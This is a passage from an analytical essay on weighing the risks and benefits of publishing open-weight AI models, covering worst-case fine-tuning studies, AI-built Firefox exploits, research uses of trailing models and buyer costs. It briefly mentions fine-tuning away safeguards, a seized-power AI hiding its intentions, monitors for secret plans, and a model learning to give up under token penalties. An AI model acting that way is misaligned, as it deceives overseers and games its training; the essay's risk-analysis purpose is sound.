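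How much weak safeguards matter depends on the attacker. Anyone with a model's weights and enough skill can train its safeguards away, so a skilled group can choose the strongest open model and ignore how often it refuses. An unskilled person may take whichever model complies immediately, but people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A trailing model with weak safeguards therefore adds risk mainly if it is better than those versions.

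Finally, a release may supply something that stronger models lack. Dogwood, the hypothetical model that is poor at coding but best at Swahili, would also write the most convincing scam messages in Swahili, and the recipients may have weaker spam filters than English speakers. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company looked for such additions before it published Inkling, which was not among the most capable models. The company considered whether Inkling could make a harmful skill much easier to use because it handles images and sound, or because it is easy to customize and run. The company thought it important but insufficient to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities.

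### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made the best-known attempt to measure marginal risk. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this measures the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will alter it first. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could improve a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

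They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Correcting laboratory procedures, practical knowledge, questions about creating threats | Security puzzles and five simulated networks |
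| Altered gpt-oss against o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Behind on the puzzles; both scored zero on the networks without hints |
| Altered gpt-oss against open models | Usually the best, but with a clear lead on only one of the four tests | No comparison |
| Against experts | Still worse at correcting laboratory procedures | Far below what the researchers expected of a professional |

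The extra training improved the biology results considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. It hardly affected the hacking results, where most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. A patient attacker could make that many attempts when searching code in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

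Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The study may overstate the danger of gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, and part of gpt-oss's lead in biology may come from that training. It may also understate the danger, because most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and a more inventive attacker might have drawn out more ability than OpenAI did. The hacking results are weak evidence about marginal risk, because they compare gpt-oss only with a model that nobody could download.

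The study's method is now more useful than its findings. It found that models from mid-2025 could not carry out complex attacks from start to finish, but much stronger open models have come out since.

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling in 2026. It ran its own tests, which included harmful requests in 17 languages, and a training study to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for deception and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

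Few developers do this much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, proposes evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. It checked for four such practices in 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Many of these models were probably too weak to matter, but outsiders cannot tell which ones. A developer's assurance that its release adds nothing to existing risk often rests on little more than a low score on general benchmarks.

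A small developer may be unable to afford a study like OpenAI's, but it can run the same public tests of dangerous skills on its own model and on the best one people can already download, using similar hardware and settings. If its model is clearly behind in every field and no cheaper to run, there is little reason to pay for more testing. If its model comes close or leads in any field, the developer can focus its testing budget there.

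### Open models and hacking in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Without human guidance, it could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers later said GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind.

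This let people check predictions about open models against events. Over a month after the weights came out, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

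A wave of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also mentions reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched, and a suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works.

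Neither the September calm nor the October wave settles the question. The person who announces a flaw is often a defender who found it and is getting it repaired, and a theft alone does not show that the thieves used an open model. The calm is also weak evidence, because GLM-5.3 may not have been as strong as Lambert assumed. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI based its estimate of the cyber lag on GLM-5.3. That lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that Mythos was far above the earlier trend, so a model that only matches those from just before it would be a poor substitute.

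The clearest evidence of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 comes from an experiment with the Firefox browser. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work.

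The attack was harder than those figures suggest. Ament and colleagues had spent over $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after they had spent about as much again. Lambert noted that a criminal would also have to get victims to visit the page. The attacks on the most recent versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Still, this kind of attack used to require considerable expertise or special access to a closed model, so GLM-5.3 probably added risk in this field. To measure how much, someone would have to give GLM-5.2 the same task.

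Reports about AI and hacking often mix incidents involving open models with those involving closed ones. Only the open-model incidents are direct evidence about whether to publish weights.

| What happened | Model | Weights | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on six Firefox versions | GLM-5.3 | Open | Experiment |
| Three of 13 multi-stage attacks completed at least once | GLM-5.3 | Open | Simulation by the security firm Irregular |
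| Accidental break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's models | Closed | Real incident |
| Fake sexual images of real people | Various image models | Open | Real incidents |

The Irregular result was the best the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face shows that closed models can do damage too, and an open model, GLM-5.2, helped Hugging Face defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, called this overstated. One successful defence is too little evidence to show who is right.

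Saxe had made the broader case for defenders in July, before GLM-5.3. He argued that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before they release it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less to what it can do. He also argued that American developers should publish stronger open models, because it is more dangerous for Western companies to run Chinese-controlled models on their servers than for attackers to gain another tool. On that view, the marginal risk of a release could even be negative. But companies would have to switch from the Chinese models, and few will switch to a much worse one.

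The advantages Saxe describes depend on defenders acting quickly. In the Firefox experiment, they were too slow. Mozilla had already written the fixes, but GLM-5.3 could attack users who were still waiting for them. Ament and colleagues recommended keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users sooner. They made no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

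GLM-5.3's weights are public, so any harm they make possible is part of the existing risk. A developer who releases a model that is worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 and no cheaper to run would add little to that risk, whichever side of the dispute is right.

### If the existing risk keeps rising

A serious objection to judging each release by what it adds is that every published model becomes part of the existing risk against which people judge the next one. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it raises expected harm by less than 5%, and twelve developers in turn each publish a model that raises it by 4%. Every release passes, but together they raise expected harm by 60%.

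Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticized OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss as a moving target. Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues had themselves warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels in small steps. They recommended assessing absolute risk, the total harm a model could do, as well as marginal risk.

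The most direct way to keep risk from building up over successive releases is to limit absolute risk. A developer can set a fixed limit, or follow one set by law, and decline to publish any model that exceeds it, even if others have published something similar. Such a limit may, however, block a release that would have added no risk. The developer could instead keep comparing against existing risk but use a fixed starting date, measuring how much risk open models have added since, say, January 2026. That would show the cumulative rise, but not which developer should stop.

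The objection applies mainly to leading developers. A release adds to the total harm when it gives some attacker a tool that is more capable, cheaper or easier to use than those already available. Models that are no better in any of these ways add nothing, however many are released. Z.ai's releases show how quickly a better tool can appear. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in June 2026, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in August. A trailing developer might make an existing capability much cheaper, and should count that as an addition to the harm.

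A developer may also argue that holding back its model would achieve nothing while others continue to publish. This can be true of the marginal risk from one release, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the total risk keeps rising. Restraint would work only if the leading developers agreed to it, and Saxe doubts that the United States and China could cooperate closely enough to stop powerful models from spreading.

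Defences can improve too, so harm does not always rise as much as model capabilities do. A browser maker that ships fixes faster reduces the danger from every model already published. Thinking Machines therefore argues that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish later. But defenders have less time than they used to. The lag AISI found in cyber skills was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

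Scott Alexander accepts that the risk will rise but argues for waiting anyway. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that governments will do little until there is a visible disaster, then do a great deal. If criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects governments to ban them long before the internet collapses. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political support and probably fail, and that open models might turn out to be manageable. He does not extend this reasoning to an AI that tries to seize power, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

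Biological weapons are a harder case for him. He notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and expects AI to make their attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would serve as a warning. The strongest counterargument, which he also gives, is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try in the short period between those two points. Even if a small attack did come first, a ban would stop new releases, but people would still have the weights they had already downloaded, including those of the model used in the attack.

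## Estimating what researchers gain

Developers often justify a release by saying that it will help research. This benefit counts only if researchers could not get it from models they can already download. Whether a trailing model offers them anything new depends on what a study needs, which may be a model's weights, a strong model, or neither.

| Research question | Needs weights? | Needs a strong model? |
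|---|---|---|
| How well do the best models solve mathematics problems? | No, prompts are enough | Yes |
| Which internal values change when a model refuses a request? | Yes | Only if weaker models work differently |
| When in training does a model memorise a passage? | Yes, from many checkpoints, plus the training data | No |
| How many websites forbid AI companies to collect their text? | No | No |

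Researchers can run a large study using only prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 models on 42 kinds of task this way. The commercial services cost about $38,000, and the open models were not free to test either, since they required 19,500 GPU hours.

Other work needs either both weights and a strong model or neither. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger open model, Qwen3-32B, to grade thousands of answers from the Apertus model on a scale from 1 to 9. Each answer's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave to each. The same project included a measurement that required no model. The researchers checked which of the web's largest sites had opted out of AI data collection, and found that dropping those sites removed about 8% of their English text and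 4% of the rest.

### How researchers use open models

The most detailed count is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It covers eight popular families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. The team searched for papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of these families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights.

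| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or field | 67% |
| Examination | Study its weights or internal values | 27% |
| Compression | Make it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Change its parts in some other way | 16% |
| Continued pre-training | Add general knowledge from a large body of new text | 8% |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% |
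| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. The 258 papers are 46% of those reviewed, but 46% is not the share of AI research that needs weights. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, and many others just mentioned one.

The researchers also looked at 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of them prompted the model and none fine-tuned it. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's service. That service shows users only a few summary figures about the training, and while the study was under way, OpenAI halved the amount of data users could upload.

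A model does not have to be strong to be useful for this kind of work. GPT-2 dates from 2019, yet it accounts for 49 of the 258 papers. In 2021, researchers at Stanford used it to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way of adapting a model without changing most of its weights, and their paper has more than 4,000 citations. GPT-3 was already available, but researchers testing a new method often prefer a small model because they can run many experiments on it cheaply.

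The study cannot show what a trailing release adds, because Miller and colleagues selected the model families partly by downloads and leaderboard scores. They acknowledge that this leaves out weaker models that researchers value for their training data or checkpoints. Individual releases give a better idea of what such models contribute.

### Four releases that trailed their rivals

| Model | Developer | Largest size | Published besides the weights |
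|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (2022) | Meta | 175 billion weights | Code and a logbook of the training |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an open collaboration | 176 billion | Code, a training diary and data tools |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss universities and a national computing centre | 70 billion | Checkpoints, code and scripts that rebuild the data |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit | 32 billion | Data, checkpoints, code and logs from every stage |

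Meta built OPT to give researchers a model like GPT-3 that they could inspect. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3, by then two years old, on ten of sixteen standard tests. OPT-175B handled direct instructions badly, tended to get stuck repeating itself, and produced more toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's newer PaLM. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion weights, but researchers had to apply for the largest.

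The smaller sizes became a standard of comparison. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained a family of models on as many tokens as OPT and gave five of them the same dimensions as an OPT model. The small Pythia models scored as well as OPT's, even though they used a faster arrangement of layers that earlier work had suggested makes small models worse. *μ-MoE* (2025), a study of pruning, which removes weights to reduce the computation needed to run a model, still included OPT among the models it described. Its table of OPT models lists download names for the eight smaller sizes but not for the 175-billion-parameter model. Much of OPT's lasting value may therefore come from the models that anyone could download.

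More than 1,200 people joined the collaboration that built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, describe training it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. In Liang and colleagues' English tests, it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT. Closed models led on all the main tasks, but Liang and colleagues thought OPT, BLOOM and the Chinese model GLM-130B had greatly narrowed the gap within a year.

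Because BLOOM was trained on many languages, it was useful for research that a better English model could not support. Muennighoff and colleagues, from the same collaboration, fine-tuned it on a wide range of multilingual tasks to make BLOOMZ. BLOOM had done little better than guessing on several multilingual reasoning tests. BLOOMZ did much better, even though its fine-tuning data did not include those tasks. T0, an earlier English-only model made in a similar way, did badly.

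Apertus, the Swiss national model, trailed further behind. Its 70-billion-parameter version averaged 58.9% on tests of factual knowledge, against 66.7% for Llama 3.1 70B and 72.5% for Qwen 2.5 72B, both from the year before. But its training data included a planned experiment, which continued research on memorisation by Xu and colleagues in the same project. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the data, some once and others up to 128 times, and published the list. They had used a training method meant to stop word-for-word memorisation, and found that it worked even on passages that appeared 128 times. Anyone can now use the list to check which passages the model reproduces, a test outsiders cannot run on a model whose training data they have never seen.

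Olmo 3 came close to its rivals. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, compared its best version with other open models, including Apertus:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 9.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 27.9 |
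| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 26.0 |

Unlike Olmo and Qwen, Apertus does not write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which probably explains much of its deficit. Qwen 3 32B was the better model for programming and science, but Alibaba had not released its base model or training data.

Those omissions matter in research on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers. Researchers usually start from an open-weight model with hidden training data. If that data contained the test problems, the model may have partly memorized the answers, and almost any further training may raise its score. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones did. With such a model, a researcher cannot tell whether a method taught it to reason. The Olmo team published a base model with all its data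 and removed overlapping problems from the reinforcement learning set, so that others could test their methods without this doubt.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presented OLMo 2, Olmo's predecessor, as competitive with the best open-weight models of its size, but by the end of the year its 32-billion-parameter version solved under 1% of the AIME 2025 problems. The Apertus team could still use such material from OLMo 2 to test their own design. They trained their models on the same text as OLMo 2, in the same order, for the first 20,000 steps. Their one-billion-parameter model predicted text as well as OLMo 2's after 46% fewer tokens, and their seven-billion-parameter model did so after 30% fewer. The data was identical, so it could not explain the improvement, and the team could not have made this comparison with OLMo 2's weights alone.

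### Pythia, a weak family built for experiments

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, led the work on Pythia, whose largest model has only 12 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, each twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without duplicates. Within each set of eight, the models trained on the same text in the same order. The team kept 154 checkpoints of each model, while some sizes in the OPT family had only two and some in the BLOOM family had only eight. It also used the same design at every size, even where it expected this to hurt the small models, to make the sizes easier to compare.

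This let the researchers change one thing at a time. To study gender bias, they went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models scored lower on a test of bias. Everything else about the training was the same, so the pronouns must have caused the drop.

They also found that a model is no more likely to memorise a passage it reads early in training than one it reads late. A developer therefore cannot protect private text by moving it to the start. In a third experiment, models with at least 2.8 billion weights did better on questions whose terms were common in the training data, but only after about 45% of the training. Smaller models mostly did not show the effect. Someone with only the final weights of a large model could have found the effect but not when it appeared.

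Others have since used Pythia for different work, such as *Hidden Holes* (2024), which applies topology, the mathematics of shape, to language models. Pythia is a poor choice for writing software, and many later models beat it on every ordinary test. But a stronger model without checkpoints cannot replace it in these experiments, so for these researchers it is not dominated.

### What a failed run can teach

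A model may be mediocre because its developer made a choice that other developers are about to make. If the developer explains what went wrong, the others can avoid the same mistake. Most papers describe only the final recipe, partly because testing every change made during a large run would cost too much.

Meta's logbook for OPT-175B was unusual in recording what went wrong during training. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, also sometimes shot up. Zhang and colleagues found that they could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. They also report remedies that failed. For example, they tried a simpler training algorithm but switched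 back when it stopped making progress.

BLOOM's developers had similar trouble with a trial model of 104 billion weights. They suspected float16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and cannot hold very large values. For the final run they switched to bfloat16, which covers a much wider range with less precision, and the loss spiked only once. OPT-175B, which was almost the same size, had kept its weights in float16. The comparison suggests that the format mattered, though the two teams also used different data and code.

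BLOOM's record also shows a probable mistake. During the trial, the team added a layer that made training more stable but weakened the model on tasks it had seen no examples of. They kept the layer in the final model. Le Scao and colleagues later acknowledged that the change of format might have made it unnecessary. Other developers can learn from this to test the format before adding the layer.

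Some failures appear only in long runs. Late in the training of Apertus, the team tried an eight-bit number format that made training 26% faster. After about 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and they went back to the old format. A team that had tested the eight-bit format for only 100 billion tokens would probably have seen just the higher speed. Eight-bit training might have worked with some design changes that Apertus lacked.

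A developer can make a rough estimate of what such a report is worth. If n later teams would each have made the same mistake with probability p, at a cost of c, the report saves them up to

n × p × c.

With 20 teams, a one-in-four probability and a cost of $200,000, the estimate is $1 million. The true figure would be lower if some teams never read the report, or if its explanation of the cause was wrong and led them to avoid a method that would have worked.

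These benefits do not depend on the model's quality, and most do not depend on the weights either. A developer with a poor model could publish its training logbook and keep the weights private. Publishing both lets outsiders check the developer's explanation, but other developers learn little about what to avoid from weights released with hardly any training record, such as those of xAI's Grok-1.

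### Where the gains run out

Findings on small or weak models may not hold for strong ones. Pythia models with fewer than 2.8 billion weights showed almost no link between how common a term was and whether they answered correctly. Le Scao and colleagues chose much of BLOOM's design by testing models of 1.3 billion weights. Other researchers then found that models above about 6.7 billion weights develop a few unusually large internal values, which made the BLOOM team doubt that its tests applied to the full model. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training visibly helped the 8-billion-weight Apertus model but hardly affected the 70-billion one. The Apertus team suspected that the rate had been too low all along but had no time to check.

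A weak model is less useful when a study concerns an ability it lacks. For example, a model that cannot carry out a long plan is of little use for testing whether monitors would catch a model secretly pursuing one. Researchers can still use the weak model to develop a method cheaply, as long as they repeat the main result on a stronger model.

Missing training data also limits research. None of the eight families in the CSET study came with its pre-training data. OPT-175B did surprisingly well on a set of test conversations, and Zhang and colleagues worried that the model had already seen them. They had the training text, so they could search it for the first conversation in the set, and they did not find it.

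Finally, another model adds little if it is similar to those already available. In the CSET sample, GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral account for 223 of the 258 papers. Falcon, a family from the United Arab Emirates that came out at about the same time as Llama 2, accounts for 12. The comparison is rough because the search for "Falcon" probably also caught papers about other things called Falcon. Researchers have reason to stay with a familiar model, since they can compare their results with earlier ones and reuse other people's tools. A second or third family helps them check whether a finding holds beyond the first, but a twentieth adds much less.

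A developer that expects its release to help research should be able to name a study that researchers could do with its model but not with Pythia, Olmo 3 or a stronger open-weight model. An unusual language, a planted experiment or a full set of checkpoints might make such a study possible. If the developer cannot name one, it should count the research benefit as close to zero.

### Safety research or faster capabilities

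People who worry about dangerous AI mostly agree that open weights help research, but they disagree about which kind. Safety research is meant to make AI reliable and controllable, while capabilities research is meant to make it more powerful. If open weights mainly help capabilities research, publishing them could lead to dangerous systems sooner.

Those who favour publishing argue that finished weights are more useful for safety research than for capabilities research. Much safety research checks the properties of existing models, whereas capabilities researchers want to know how to train the next one, and finished weights reveal little about training. Fewer people also work on safety, so more easy discoveries may remain in that field.

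Their opponents point to Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022. It was not the most advanced, but its users developed better ways to fine-tune and merge models and to control the poses and outlines in a picture. Open models may also lead to more products and therefore more investment. Some people think existing models need only better surrounding software to become far more capable. If so, it matters a great deal how many people can experiment with them. A common reply is that anyone can build such software around a closed model, so most of it would have appeared anyway.

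In the CSET figures, fine-tuning and compression, which researchers often use to make models more capable or efficient, are together far more common than examination. This does not settle the question, because each category mixes the two kinds of research. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that examined Llama 2 and Mistral, found the layers most important for safety, and edited them to resist jailbreaks. Another team used access to a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's answers. Some safety research does not need open weights. Researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on a handful of examples through OpenAI's service.

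Releasing only the weights of a trailing model probably helps safety a little more than capabilities. The leading developers have better models and would learn almost nothing from the weights, while many outside safety researchers depend on open weights. But those researchers already have plenty of models to choose from, so the safety benefit is small too.

Publishing the training methods helps anyone who trains models, including developers trying to build more powerful ones. The Apertus design reached the same loss as the team's earlier one with 30–40% fewer tokens, and the Olmo team made its reinforcement learning about four times as fast. The leading companies may have found similar methods already, so less advanced developers probably benefit most. A fully open release gives safety researchers more to study than the weights alone would, but it also does more to speed up capabilities.

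Some critics see little danger in today's releases but object to the habit of publishing. They fear that a developer that has promoted openness as a principle will find it hard to stop once its models become dangerous. They want developers to state, with each release, the point at which they will stop publishing weights. A developer whose models are far from that point would give up almost nothing by stating it now, and researchers would still get the model.

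## Estimating what companies and governments gain

Companies and government agencies usually want a model for a particular job, and the strongest model is not always the best one to buy. A weaker open model may cost less per finished task. It may also let the buyer keep its data in house, fine-tune the model, keep using one fixed version, or use a supplier that its government accepts. As with research, each benefit counts only if a better open model would not provide it equally well.

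### Price per finished task

Amazon's chief technology officer believes companies are moving to cheaper open models to control their spending (Nolan, 2026, *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*). Amazon sells access to such models, so he has an interest in saying this, but buyers do worry about cost. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 59% of senior executives said their organisation had spent significantly more on AI than expected, by 24% on average (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

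In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Adam Bien compares Ergo with the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 on one job, turning a podcast transcript into titles, checked links and a summary. Both models took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Opus returned 32 checked links to Ergo's 20, and it asked before including a personal topic that Ergo included without asking. However, Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found that one startup's team was joining another company. Bien thought Opus's advantages were worth three to five times the price for this job, but he planned to use Ergo for the next episodes. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence of which model is better value in general.

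To compare models on price, a buyer has to include failed attempts and the cost of catching them. If the buyer repeats a task until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, then

cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

Suppose a weak model costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a strong one costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. If software checks the result for free, a finished task costs $0.60 with the weak model and $1.25 with the strong one. If an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $10.60 and $7.50, making the strong model cheaper. Weak models therefore suit work that software can check, such as code with a good set of tests, or work where mistakes hardly matter.

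A better open model can replace a weaker one when it costs no more per finished task, but sometimes it costs more. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most tests, but on its private coding test, Amazon measured an average cost per attempt of $1.58 for Kimi and $1.41 for Ergo. Dividing by their success rates gives about $2.70 per solved task for Kimi and $2.16 for Ergo. Kimi also took 21.7 minutes per task, compared with 14.3 for Ergo.

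Much smaller models can save more. The technology firm Presidio told Millward that models with under 100 billion weights could do a good amount of coding work. It was giving powerful laptops to about 50 of its heaviest AI users so they could run small models themselves. They could not do this with a better model that needs a server.

### Data, fine-tuning and a fixed version

Reflection, an American startup, published its first model, Beam, in October 2026. Its chief executive argued that a company can own its AI only if the model is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). This is a reason to choose an open model over a closed one, but it applies equally to open models that are better than Beam.

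A buyer's control over its data depends on where the model runs. A bank that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines sends no more data to China than if it ran Beam. If it rents either model, it must rely on the inference provider's promises, such as Amazon's promise not to retain data sent to Ergo on Bedrock. A weaker model helps a buyer protect its data only if it fits on the buyer's own hardware and the better model does not.

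A buyer that plans to fine-tune would normally start from the best model available, because there is less to teach it. A weaker model can be the better starting point if it is cheaper to train, if its developer has also published the base model, or if its licence is more generous. Beam has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta released Muse Spark Open a day before Beam's weights, under a licence that requires products built on the model to display its name. A company with more than $20 million in revenue also needs a separate agreement with Meta to sell access to the model. A large company that wants to resell a fine-tuned model might therefore choose Beam even if Muse Spark Open scores higher.

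Every downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so stability is rarely a reason to prefer the weaker of two open models. However, a company that has already built and tested a product on an older model may keep that model because testing a replacement would cost more than the improvement is worth. That explains why old models stay in use, but it does not help a new release that is weaker than its rivals.

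### A supplier the buyer may use

Some organisations do not want to use Chinese models and others cannot, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) noted in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*. An organisation that merely prefers another supplier may still choose a Chinese model if it is much better.

Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's model and chip teams, told Millward that customers wanted an American open-weight model because of concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply.

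Continuity of supply matters even though nobody can take away a model that a company has already downloaded, because the company may still depend on the developer for new versions, fixes and support. If a new law forbade it to use later Chinese releases, it would have to keep an ageing model or move its products to another one. Security concerns also remain when a model runs locally, because buyers cannot check the weights for hidden faults.

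Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the alternative. Many users do not share the concern, and Chinese models ranked highest among open models on OpenRouter when Beam came out. But those rankings may underrepresent agencies and regulated companies, because those with the strictest rules may not send their data through an outside service.

A developer that relies on this demand should estimate how long it will last, because a rule against Chinese models does not protect a weak American model from other American models. When Ergo launched in December, Amazon's chief AI officer, Matt Wood, said there was no competitive American open-weight model. He was promoting a rival to Beam, but by then Beam had been out for more than six weeks, and at least one other American model was clearly ahead of Beam.

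### Reflection's Beam

Beam has 501 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. Reflection announced it on October 5, 2026, and released the weights on October 16. The company said Beam scored about the same as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its own tests (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August.

Amazon later tested Beam alongside Ergo. These are four of the coding results for other open models, with higher scores better:

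| Test | Beam (US) | Inkling 2 Small (US) | Mistral Large 4 (France) | GLM 5.3 (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 42.0 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 9.0 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 4.5 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| Code Quality (private) | 5.4 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 28.1 |

Amazon competes with Reflection and ran most of these tests itself, so it may not have found the best settings for Beam. But Beam also ranks only tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's independent Intelligence Index, with a score of 30, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

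Reflection promoted Beam mainly on efficiency, claiming that it needed three to four times less computation to run than its rivals (Pogorelec, 2026, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*). During reinforcement learning, Reflection had penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Its co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou said that if developers apply this penalty carelessly, the model learns to give up, because failing takes fewer tokens than solving the task (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). He said that with enough training a model learns to solve the task and use fewer tokens, and that Beam's shorter answers involved no sacrifice.

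The claim leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know:

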